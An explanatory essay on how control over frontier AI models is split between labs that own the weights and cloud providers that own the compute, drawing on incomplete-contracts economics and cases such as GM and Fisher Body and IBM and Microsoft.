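# Who controls frontier AI models when labs own the weights and cloud companies own the computers

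## Weights, computers and the three powers over a model

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the most capable AI systems of their time. Running one takes a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and many specialised computers, called compute. Google owns both. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are labs (companies that train frontier models), own their weights but rent nearly all of their computers from cloud providers. The contracts between labs and cloud providers settle prices, volumes and much else, but they cannot cover every event and may not settle what happens if a model is found to be dangerous.

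A case like this arose in June 2026, just after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models, including Fable 5, through its Bedrock service (Anthropic, *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, reported that Amazon researchers had got information useful for cyberattacks out of Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), gives a more cautious account, citing one unnamed source and describing Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. The Commerce Department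 then ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody.

Amazon rented computers to Anthropic, sold its models and, if the reports are right, helped to raise the alarm, but Anthropic switched the model off. Whether Amazon could have switched it off alone, and for which customers, depends on who owned and who operated the computers running each copy of the model.

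### What weights and compute are

A language model is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The weights are the many billions of numbers it uses, and they start out random. In training, computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Post-training then adjusts the same weights with smaller sets of examples and with scores for good and bad answers, so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. In inference, computers run the calculation with these weights to answer a user's question.

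Training and inference both require enormous amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of compute, at the end of 2025. OpenAI put the electricity at 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. In 2025, it used about half its compute for research and training and the other half for inference. A cloud provider that withdrew its machines would therefore disrupt both the model a lab is selling and the one it is still building.

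Weights are much easier to copy than compute is to build. Anyone with access to the file can duplicate it, and the copy works as well as the original. Adding another million chips, with the buildings, power lines and cooling they need, takes years and billions of dollars. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat compute as the main point at which a government could stop dangerous AI work, and they warn that once weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard. The paper is about governments, but cloud providers face the same problem, since they can switch off their own machines but not a copy of the model running elsewhere.

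### From the chip to the user

Several layers of companies lie between a chip and a person typing a question. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and others, such as TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Cloud providers install them in data centres and rent them out. Labs train models on them, other businesses build products on the models, and consumers and companies use those products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces these links through more than 13,000 public documents and identifies about 9,700 organisations. It describes the result as a network rather than a chain, because one company often works in several layers, and argues that dependence on a scarce input gives its supplier power. The map leaves out private deals, a gap that matters here because labs and cloud providers keep most of their contract terms private.

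Day-to-day control of a model depends most on its host, the company that operates the machines on which a given copy runs. A popular model runs as many copies, so it can have several hosts at once. For example, customers can reach Claude, Anthropic's family of models, by different routes that look similar on a bill.

The simplest way for a customer to use a model is through the lab's own service. For example, a customer can use Anthropic's app or connect software to Anthropic's API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Anthropic is the host because it runs the service, mostly on rented machines. The cloud provider does not handle the requests, but it can cut off Anthropic's access to the machines.

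On Bedrock, by contrast, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the models on infrastructure it controls and limits how much each customer may use. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each lab's models in a dedicated AWS account that the lab cannot access. AWS also sets the dates on which it retires Claude models from Bedrock, which can differ from Anthropic's own dates. AWS checks for abuse too. According to *Data retention*, a page of AWS's Bedrock documentation, some labs require human review of customers' content as a condition of access to their models, but AWS staff do the reviewing and the lab does not see the content. These labs therefore rely on AWS to notice and report misuse.

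In May 2026, AWS (2026) opened a further service that combines the two arrangements. Customers sign in and pay through their Amazon accounts, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the machines and software that produce the answers, sets the usage limits and processes the data. Anthropic is therefore the host. Because Amazon runs the sign-in and billing, it could presumably block a customer's access, but it could not look inside the service or change what the model does.

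A lab can also give the weights away, as Amazon has done with its model Ergo. Gupta's *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* describes Ergo as weaker than the closed frontier models and more expensive for a business to run itself. Anyone with suitable machines can download such a model and host it, and the lab cannot shut those copies down.

### Halting, modifying and restricting

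Someone might want to halt a dangerous model by stopping its training or operation, modify it by changing its weights or safeguards, or restrict it by limiting who may use it and for what. These three actions require quite different resources. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how labs should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, lists twenty measures, from blocking a single user to destroying the model's files, and nearly all of them fit into one of these three categories.

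Halting a model requires control of the computers it runs on. A cloud provider can cut the electricity or close the lab's account without knowing how the model works, even during training, when the model has no users and perhaps nobody outside the lab knows it exists. The lab can shut down its own service with a command. But each can halt only the copies it can reach. If a model runs on three clouds, either all three hosts must act or the lab must have the right and the technical means to withdraw it from each. *Deployment Corrections* says that cloud providers may share the lab's ability to remove a model from use, depending on their legal and technical permissions. Halting also becomes more disruptive with time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days in 2022, before many customers had come to depend on either. By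 contrast, stopping a model built into thousands of businesses' software can itself do harm.

Modifying a model takes much more, because changing the weights requires a copy of them, compute to continue the training, and staff who understand how the lab trained the model. Even then the result may disappoint, since the usual methods steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Some safeguards are outside the weights, such as a filter that checks each answer and blocks computer viruses, and whoever runs the software around the model can change those without retraining anything. *Deployment Corrections* treats removing particular features as something only the lab can do. That is probably right for most cloud providers but less certain for Microsoft or Amazon, which employ their own model-builders. Still, a company that has the weights lacks the lab's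 training data, its tests and its experience with that particular model.

Restricting a model requires control over accounts and access, and some knowledge of who the users are. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which criminals and political groups misuse a model that can act on its own. The lab cuts the number of requests per hour for everyone except customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services. A host can also restrict a model. AWS warns in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may suspend a customer's access to one model or to the whole service.

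If a lab can't tell which users a restriction covers, it may have to cut off everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company argued that it had no choice but to disable the models for all users. It presumably had no quick way to check customers' citizenship.

Labs often restrict a model before the public has seen it. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from general release (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Governments may also want a say. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported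 that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Four kinds of claim on a model

When people say a company "has" a model, they may mean that it owns the weights, holds a copy, has a licence, or owns shares in the lab. Any one of these can be true without the others.

An owner can normally make any decision about its property that it has not signed away and the law does not forbid. Economists call this a residual control right. But the legal basis for owning weights is weaker than one might expect. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably does not protect weights, because it protects human authorship and an automated process largely determines their values. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight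 Foundation Models* (2026) reaches a similar view but notes that there is no settled precedent. In practice, a lab's ownership depends heavily on secrecy, contracts, and keeping the number of copies small.

AWS holds copies of Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so it can stop them from running. Physical possession alone does not give AWS the right to retrain those copies or use them for any purpose it likes.

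A licence determines what its holder may do with a model, for how long, and whether anyone else may have the same permission. For years Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. After the exclusivity ended in 2026, OpenAI's models became available on all three large American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). A company with a licence but no copy of the weights has to rely on the lab to hand them over, or go to court.

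Shares give their holder a claim on a company's profits, and sometimes votes, but not ownership of the weights. A shareholder who wants a model stopped has to persuade the lab's directors or managers to stop it. Amazon does not own the weights of Anthropic's models, even though it owns shares in Anthropic, holds copies of the models and has permission to sell them.

### Who trains models and who owns computers

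The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. The table takes its figures for compute use from Epoch AI and its figures for ownership from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The figures for use are middle estimates with wide margins of error, so Google DeepMind may well have used more than OpenAI.

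| Company | Trains frontier models? | Owns compute on a large scale? | Compute its lab used, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | No; rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Yes | No; rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and some from SpaceX | 1.2 million |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Yes; also rents it out | 1.6 million |
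| Meta | Yes | Yes; also rents some from others | 1.0 million |
| SpaceX | Yes, through SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Yes; also rents some out | 0.6 million |
| Microsoft | Has a lab, less advanced than Google's or Meta's | Yes; also rents it out | No estimate |
| Amazon | Has a lab, less advanced than Google's or Meta's | Yes; also rents it out | No estimate |
| Oracle, CoreWeave | No | Yes; mainly to rent it out | None |

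The table shows roughly who has the means to act, but motives are harder to judge. A lab that withdraws a model loses revenue and may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The cloud provider that hosts the model also loses revenue, and perhaps some of the value of its shares in the lab, but it may have a competing model to sell. The provider may even find it more useful to threaten a shutdown than to carry one out, because the threat could win better terms from a lab that cannot quickly move elsewhere (economists call this hold-up). For each arrangement between a lab and the owner of its computers, we therefore need to ask who can halt, modify or restrict the model, and which of them has reason to.

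## How incomplete-contracts theory explains control

Since the 1970s, economists have studied what happens when two companies depend on each other's property, mostly with printing presses, coal mines and factories in mind. They start from the fact that every long contract is incomplete. Nobody can list every event that might matter over the next ten years, agree on a response to each, and describe it clearly enough for a court to enforce. Sooner or later something happens that the contract does not cover. The theory is about who decides then, and how expecting such gaps changes what both companies do beforehand.

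### Hold-up

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a company that installs a printing press and rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the company just breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just above $3,500. The company has to accept, because it has already paid for the press and has no better offer, and it loses nearly $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, it could lose up to $3,000 a day, because its only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, where it would fetch the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

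This is called hold-up. How much the victim can lose depends on its outside option, which is what it can still get if the deal breaks down.

The press owner can exploit the publisher in the same way. If the publisher has no other press at hand, the owner can pretend that the machine has broken down, or threaten to remove it. Even an illegal threat may succeed, because a newspaper loses sales every day the dispute lasts. Klein and colleagues think this may be why newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait to print, rent them. AI companies face a similar difference between training and inference. A lab can postpone a training run by a week without losing customers, but many customers would switch to a competitor if ChatGPT or Claude were unavailable for a week.

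Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, uses the term "fundamental transformation" for the change from many possible partners to one. The economist Oliver Hart explained it for the bank UBS using the example of a coal mine. Any of the country's power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first they all compete. After one has built there, the mine and the plant depend mainly on each other. A lab goes through the same change when it adapts its software to one cloud provider's chips, as does a provider when it builds a data centre for one lab.

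Hold-up can happen without an open demand for money. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) study specialised AI companies, in fields such as law and accounting, that reach customers through a larger company's AI agent. The larger company can keep to the agreed revenue split and still reduce its partner's earnings by sending customers elsewhere or adding a rival feature. A cloud provider that sells a lab's models alongside its own could do much the same.

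Even when no hold-up happens, companies that fear one pay for standby suppliers they would not otherwise need and avoid investments that would tie them to one partner. Detailed long-term contracts help, but enforcing them is slow. Klein and colleagues mention Westinghouse, which cancelled its commitments to supply uranium in the 1970s and was still in litigation nearly three years later. The other remedy is for one company to own both assets, as General Motors did when it bought its supplier Fisher Body, although economists still argue about whether hold-up was the reason for that purchase.

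### What an owner gets

The benefit of buying the other company is harder to explain than it seems. Grossman and Hart (1986) point out in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that a publisher can buy the printing company and keep its boss on as a manager, but the manager is just as self-interested as before. And if buying a supplier always reduced costs, there would be no limit to the size of firms.

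Incomplete-contracts theory distinguishes specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual control rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner of the asset. For example, a publisher's contract with the owner of a printing press might give the publisher the right to 10,000 copies of a book by June. If the book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants more copies, but the contract doesn't provide for another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print them.

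If another run is profitable, the owner and the other company can agree on a price, and in Grossman and Hart's model they always do. But the owner gets a better price because it is free to refuse. The damage happens before they bargain, because a company that expects to give away much of the gain puts less work into the relationship. Buying the other company improves the buyer's incentives but weakens the seller's, so one company should buy another only if the improvement is larger.

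In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduce ownership to the power to exclude other people from an asset, which in turn gives the owner power over people. The owner of a firm can dismiss one employee and keep the machines and everybody else, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A lab that is unhappy with the managers of a rented data centre can leave but cannot replace them, and the cloud provider can drop the lab as a customer but cannot dismiss the head of the lab's safety team. A company that owned both the lab and the data centre could replace the managers or dismiss the head of safety.

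The best owner is sometimes a person who invests nothing. Hart and Moore imagine a chef who could learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100. A tycoon would value the resulting meals, served at sea, at 240, and nobody else would want them. If the yacht's skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn. If the tycoon owns it, anyone can replace the skipper, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, expects half, or 120, and learns. The tycoon should own the yacht because no deal can work without him. By the same logic, a lab whose researchers are hard to replace has a strong claim to own the weights, regardless of who pays for the computers.

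Hart and Moore also distinguish control from profit. A company can get a share of another's profits by contract. It needs to own the assets only if it wants to make the decisions.

### An illustration with numbers

Some pairs of assets are useless apart, such as a lock and its key or a railway track and its trains. Hart and Moore prove that one party should own both.

As an illustration, take a lab that can put effort into improving a model and a cloud provider that can put effort into improving the computers it runs on. Either party's effort, x, creates value of x and costs that party x²/2, so each additional bit of effort costs more than the last. The contract cannot specify effort, and the two companies bargain over the value after they have done the work. If the deal collapsed, the party could still keep a share s of the value it had created. The companies split the rest equally. The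 party's profit from its effort is then

sx + (1 − s)x/2 − x²/2

and it does best by choosing x = (1 + s)/2.

A party that could keep nothing outside the deal (s = 0) chooses an effort of 0.5. The surplus, meaning value minus cost, is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If it could keep 60 percent (s = 0.6), it chooses 0.8 and the surplus is 0.48. If it could keep everything (s = 1), it chooses 1 and the surplus is 0.5, which is the most that one party's effort can produce. The table shows the two parties' combined surplus under four arrangements.

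| Arrangement | Lab's s and effort | Provider's s and effort | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each keeps the full value of its effort | 1; effort 1 | 1; effort 1 | 1.00 |
| Separate owners, neither asset works alone | 0; effort 0.5 | 0; effort 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The lab owns both assets | 0.6; effort 0.8 | 0; effort 0.5 | 0.855 |
| Separate owners, each can find another partner | 0.6; effort 0.8 | 0.6; effort 0.8 | 0.96 |

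When neither asset works alone, separate owners produce 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75. If the lab owns both, it can carry on without the provider, though less well because it would lack the provider's staff, so its s rises to 0.6. The provider works as hard as before, because the computers it lost were no use to it without the weights. The total rises to 0.48 + 0.375 = 0.855. In this example, the total would be the same if the provider owned both, so one owner is better than two, but it doesn't matter which one.

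The conclusion reverses in the last row, where the lab can take its weights to another provider and the provider can rent its chips to another lab. Separate ownership then beats a single owner by 0.96 to 0.855. Weights and compute fall somewhere between these two cases. Weights are useless without a computer, but several companies own suitable computers, and those computers can run many things besides one lab's model. A lab that lost its main provider tomorrow would probably be close to s = 0, because nobody keeps a million spare chips, but it might do much better with two years to prepare.

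### Control without ownership

A contract can shift control from one party to another as circumstances change. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, consider an entrepreneur who has an idea but no money and an investor who can fund it. The investor cares only about profit, but the entrepreneur also enjoys running the business and might keep it going when it ought to close. But an investor who always had control might close a business that was worth keeping. Sometimes the best solution is to let the entrepreneur decide while things go well and the investor decide when they go badly. Ordinary debt does roughly this, since a lender can seize a borrower's property only after a missed payment.

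Contingent control of this kind requires an event that both sides, and if necessary a court, can recognise. A missed payment is easy to recognise, but it would be much harder to establish that a model had become dangerous or that a lab had built artificial general intelligence. A clause in Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI depended on the second of these events.

A lack of money can also put control in the wrong hands from the beginning. In *The Management of Innovation* (1994), Aghion and Tirole examine a research unit working on an invention for a customer. Nobody can describe the invention in advance, so the contract can only settle who will own it. If the research unit's effort matters more than the customer's investment, the research unit should own the invention. But a research unit with no cash cannot pay the customer to give up ownership, and a customer with the stronger bargaining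 position may insist on owning the invention even though it will be worse as a result. A young lab that needs billions of dollars of computing is in a similar position and may sign away rights it would have kept if it had been richer.

Having the right to decide is also different from being able to use it well. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a boss and a subordinate choosing between projects, some of which would be disastrous. The boss has formal authority, the right to choose. But a boss who has not had time to study the projects does better to approve whatever the subordinate recommends than to pick one at random. The subordinate then has real authority. A busier boss loses more real authority, although subordinates may work harder when they expect the boss to accept their advice.

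A lab nearly always knows more about its model than the cloud provider does. Even if the provider has the right to suspend a dangerous customer, it may have to ask the lab whether the model is dangerous.

Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* that access can give people power without ownership. They define access as the ability to use or work with a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or a person. Someone with access can learn to make the resource more valuable, which makes that person hard for the firm to replace. An owner may have less reason to specialise, because it can make money by selling the resource instead. A researcher who knows how to train a lab's next model may therefore have considerable power without owning any chips or shares. In March 2024, Microsoft got what it wanted from the AI company Inflection without buying it, by hiring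 its founders and senior staff and paying for a licence to its technology.

### Who has the stronger position

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) asked why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions. EMI developed the CT scanner, but in Hydari and Muzaffar's retelling, GE and Siemens were better placed to profit because they had the factories, sales staff and service networks. Teece called these complementary assets. Inventors are most likely to lose the profits when their invention is easy to copy and the assets needed to sell it are hard to copy.

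Control also depends on how specialised the assets are. Anyone can buy or rent a generic asset, so its owner has little power over the inventor. Cospecialised assets depend on each other, and neither works well with a substitute. Hydari and Muzaffar count compute as generic. That is reasonable for the companies they study, since a legal software firm can rent a few hundred chips from almost anyone. But very few suppliers can serve a lab that needs more than a gigawatt of computing capacity.

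In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expected in 2024 that complementary assets would concentrate the market for frontier models in a few large companies. They thought patents would protect models poorly and that secrecy and practical know-how would protect them better, at least until engineers took their knowledge to new jobs. Lasting power would come from computing, the ability to serve many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. Most newcomers would build applications on other companies' models. Strict safety rules might even strengthen the leaders, because large companies can afford the testing more easily than small ones.

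The law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees the same dependence as a sensible division of labour. Labs are good at inventing models, and cloud providers at financing and running computers. Training a frontier model is so expensive and risky that venture capitalists might refuse to fund it. Without Microsoft's money and computers, OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up. Barnett therefore asks critics of these partnerships to show how else independent labs could have entered the market as quickly. Most of the partnerships are not exclusive, and providers also invest in more than one AI company. Between July 2019 and December 2025, Microsoft took part in 26 large funding rounds for AI companies, including some of OpenAI's competitors.

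These accounts imply different bargaining outcomes. If Azoulay and colleagues are right, a lab has a poor outside option, and providers should be able to demand a large share of the profits, exclusive rights or some say over models. If Barnett is right, a lab can make providers compete for its business, and it should get better terms as its models become more popular. But a provider that has invested in several labs also has a better outside option, so the absence of exclusivity helps such providers as well as labs.

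There is evidence for both views. OpenAI and Anthropic both train frontier models on rented computers, and OpenAI is no longer bound by its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, much as Barnett would expect. Yet the largest hyperscalers' growing share of the world's AI compute fits Azoulay and colleagues better. A lab may be able to choose among providers but still need one. The ability to choose probably matters more than this dependence for prices, which the companies negotiate years ahead. In an emergency, a lab has no time to switch providers, so whoever operates the computers has the stronger position until the emergency ends.

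### Harm to people outside the deal

The theory so far covers only the companies' own gains and losses, but a dangerous model can also hurt people who have no contract with either company.

As a second example, suppose a lab discovers a serious danger in a model it is running on a provider's computers. Continuing to run it would earn the lab 10 and the provider 6, but would cause harm of 30. The lab would bear 12 of this, perhaps through lawsuits and lost customers, the provider 3, and the public the other 15.

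| | Earnings from continuing | Share of the harm | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Cloud provider | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Public | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Total | 16 | 30 | −14 |

If the lab decides alone, it halts the model, because continuing would cost it 2. But the provider would gain 3 from continuing, so it can offer the lab any amount between 2 and 3 to carry on, and both companies will be better off. The provider could also pay with a discount on computing or earlier delivery of new chips. Grossman and Hart's model allows such a deal, since an owner may give up a control right in return for a side payment.

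Giving the provider the right to halt would not change the result. The provider would continue, and the lab would pay at most 2 to stop it, less than the 3 the provider would lose. A merged company would also continue, because it would earn 16 and bear harm of only 15. The public would gain 15 from a halt, more than the companies' joint gain of 1 from continuing, but it has no part in the negotiation and may not know about it.

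A right to halt therefore protects outsiders only if its holder cannot sell it or would refuse to. A law could forbid the companies from waiving it, or the right could go to a body that earns nothing from the model. Bargaining can also fail, which in this example would protect outsiders. There may be too little time to agree, or the lab's managers may not want a written record that they accepted a discount to keep a dangerous model running.

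Some of Hart and Moore's results apply differently once harm to the public counts. They conclude that outside parties should have no control rights, but they define an outside party as someone economically independent of the others, and people whom a model might injure are not independent in that sense. They also conclude that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset, because each veto adds another person to pay off and weakens everyone's incentive to invest. If a model ought to be stopped, another person to pay off may be what is needed. In the example, a third party with a veto and an expected loss of more than 1 would prevent the deal. But the same party might also use its veto to delay a repair.

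Hart and Moore recognise that hold-up can be useful when companies would otherwise invest more than is good for the companies themselves, and that it may then be right to separate assets that would normally have one owner. If competition pushes labs to build dangerous models faster than the public would want, the argument for separating weights from compute is stronger still, although separation would also slow down harmless models.

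Harm can also come from work that a contract cannot describe well. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private company. A prison manager can look for ways to improve the prison and to save money. Some savings make the prison worse in ways the contract did not foresee, such as putting poorly trained guards in charge of violent prisoners. A private owner can make those savings without asking and keep the money. A public manager needs the government's approval and gains less, so they have weaker reasons to cut costs or make improvements. Private ownership is the worse choice when savings do a lot of hidden damage and new ideas matter little.

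Safety testing raises some of the same problems as running prisons. A contract can require a lab to test a model before release, but it cannot easily specify how imaginative the testers should be or how long they should pursue a strange result. A lab that owns its weights and earns money from every request saves money by stopping early. Unlike prisons, though, AI models depend heavily on new ideas, some of which improve safety. Taking ownership away from labs might reduce both careless cost-cutting and useful invention.

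### Objections

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the foundations of the theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argue that two companies may be able to foresee what a future product might cost and earn even if they cannot describe it. The companies can then agree in advance that each will later report what the options are worth, under rules that make lying unprofitable. A court only has to enforce the rules. If this works, the companies can do as well as if they had described everything from the start, so their inability to describe the future no longer explains why ownership matters. The objection has some force against Hart and Moore's 1990 model, which assumes that people cannot write down future events but can predict their consequences perfectly.

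Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that rules of this sort work by threatening both companies with a bad outcome if their reports disagree. Both will want to renegotiate that outcome if it arrives, and if they know this beforehand, the threat loses much of its effect. This reply assumes that the companies can't promise never to renegotiate, which is realistic for businesses that deal with each other every day. A simpler difficulty with frontier models is that a lab and a provider may have very little idea how much harm a new model could do, so even a contract about consequences would rest on guesses.

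A more practical objection is that reputation already restrains companies. Klein and colleagues recognise that companies rely heavily on informal promises, because a company that cheats one partner loses future business with others. A cloud provider that threatened to switch off a lab just to raise its prices would alarm its other customers. Grossman and Hart answer that reputation helps whether or not the companies have the same owner, so it is unclear why it should determine who owns what. Reputation also works badly when one decision is worth more than years of future business, as a decision about a very powerful model might be. It can also discourage a justified halt, because a provider may hesitate to suspend even a dangerous customer if other customers will conclude that their own service is unreliable.

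The most serious difficulty in applying the theory to AI is that people can copy weights. When a lab hands over its weights, both parties have them, whereas a printer who hands over a press no longer has it. Hart and Moore suspected that their ideas would extend to intangible assets such as goodwill, and an employee could quickly copy one of their examples, an insurance company's client list.

A lab can improve its outside option by placing copies of its weights with several hosts, in case one of them makes unreasonable demands. But each additional copy is another that somebody might steal, and a theft may end the lab's control. Azoulay and colleagues describe how Meta lost control of Llama, a language model it offered to approved researchers in early 2023. About a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. Meta still owned the model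 but could no longer keep anybody from using it. By the end of the year, start-ups and university groups had built 30 percent of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants.

The theory can account for this by looking at access instead of legal title, as Rajan and Zingales do, and at the assets that remain scarce. Azoulay and colleagues note that when Meta gives its weights away, it keeps the computers it will use to train the next version. Whoever controls those computers can still delay or prevent a more capable model, even if it is too late to recall the old one.

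## Earlier fights over complementary assets

Economists often explain hold-up with the story of General Motors and the company that made its car bodies, but much of the usual account is wrong. IBM's dealings with Microsoft in the 1980s and Microsoft's dealings with Netscape and the PC makers in the 1990s are more like the AI industry, because one side owned software and the other owned machines. Researchers have also counted control rights in hundreds of contracts between small, inventive companies and their larger partners.

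### General Motors and Fisher Body

In the 1910s, when most cars had open tops, Fisher Body was the largest maker of car bodies and an early specialist in closed ones. In 1919 it signed a ten-year contract to supply General Motors (GM) with closed bodies at cost plus 17.6 percent. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, argues that the contract protected Fisher. Once Fisher had built plants to suit GM's cars, GM could have demanded a lower price by threatening to buy elsewhere, so GM promised in advance not to buy elsewhere.

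In the standard account, the contract gave Fisher too much protection. When demand for closed cars rose sharply, Fisher exploited the pricing formula. The formula added 17.6 percent to labor costs, so a worker who cost $1,000 brought in $1,176, and Fisher hired workers when it should have bought machines. It also built its plants far from GM's factories and charged GM for the transport, with the same markup. GM bought the company in 1926 to end these practices.

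The economist Ronald Coase had doubted since the 1930s that hold-up was a common reason for mergers. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he checked the story against letters, contracts and testimony, many of them from a later antitrust case. Fisher built eight body plants between 1922 and 1925, from Tarrytown, New York, to Oakland, California, all near GM factories. Coase also found no evidence that Fisher was deliberately inefficient. Fisher sold bodies to other car makers too, and would have lost that business if its methods had been wasteful.

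Fisher was not an independent company in 1926 either. GM had bought 60 percent of its shares in 1919 for $27.6 million, although this gave GM much less control than one might expect.

| Under the 1919 agreement | GM | Fisher side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common shares | 60% | 40% |
| Trustees voting GM's shares until 1924 (all four had to agree) | 2 | 2 |
| Directors | 7 | 7 |
| Committee in charge of operations | 2 | 5 |
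| Committee in charge of finance | 3 | 2 |

The brothers could also leave in 1924, and GM seems to have wanted them at least as much as their factories. In 1918 it had tried to hire the four younger brothers, but they refused to split up the family. After 1919 it gave the brothers seats on its own board and put one of them in charge of Cadillac. Coase thinks the idea that they would have cheated a company they were helping to run is absurd.

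GM and Fisher disagreed about who should pay for new plants. Alfred Sloan, GM's president from 1923, later testified that Fisher had been unwilling to invest in plants beside GM's. GM paid for the Tarrytown plant, and in 1922 it agreed to own others and lease them to Fisher. Coase regards this as ordinary business, since customers often paid for equipment that only they would use. Klein (2007) argues in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors* that this was the real hold-up, because Fisher got GM to pay for half of the investment in new plants, contrary to their original understanding, and kept a price formula meant to reward Fisher for investing its own money.

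Suppose Fisher spent $10 million a year on labour and materials and needed plants worth $10 million. The 17.6 percent markup would bring in $1.76 million a year, a 17.6 percent return on the plants. If GM paid for half of the plants, Fisher would earn the same $1.76 million on $5 million of its own money, a 35.2 percent return.

Whether this counts as hold-up depends on what the two companies had understood in 1919, and none of the terms Coase lists from the agreement covers who would pay for new plants. The argument became bitter, and according to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), Coase all but accused Klein of making up the story to fit the theory. Coase had made the case famous himself. He recalled, in a passage quoted in *The holdup game* (2020), that it had excited little interest until he commented on it at a conference in 1987.

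Coase attributes the merger to a disagreement over where to build bodies. In late 1925 GM wanted to close Fisher's plant in Detroit and build a new one beside its own factory in Flint. The brothers wanted to expand in Detroit, where they could supply their other customers more cheaply. GM bought the remaining shares in May 1926, opened the Flint plant in November and closed the Detroit one the next year. Fisher's shareholders also had a reason to sell, because GM would be free to make its own bodies when the supply contract ended in 1929. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber also doubt the hold-up account. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000) describes the relationship before the merger as trusting and suggests that GM wanted better coordination of production and inventory, according to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006).

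The case is therefore weak evidence that hold-up forces companies to merge. It is better evidence for Grossman and Hart's idea of ownership, because GM could not decide where Fisher's plants went until it owned all of Fisher. GM's need to own its supplier may not be typical, though. A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company, made car frames mainly for GM, using machinery that suited little else, and the two companies worked together successfully for decades without merging.

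### IBM and Microsoft

In 1980 IBM, then the world's largest computer company, decided to release a personal computer within about a year. It could not design everything itself in that time, so it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system, the program on which all the others run, from Microsoft. Microsoft was a small company that did not yet have an operating system, so it bought one from another Seattle firm for less than $100,000 and adapted it.

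IBM sold the result as PC DOS, but its licence was not exclusive, so Microsoft could sell the same system to others as MS-DOS. This seemed to matter little at the time because nobody else made a computer that could run IBM's programs. IBM owned the machine, the brand, the sales force and the copyright in the BIOS, a small piece of built-in code that connected the operating system to the hardware.

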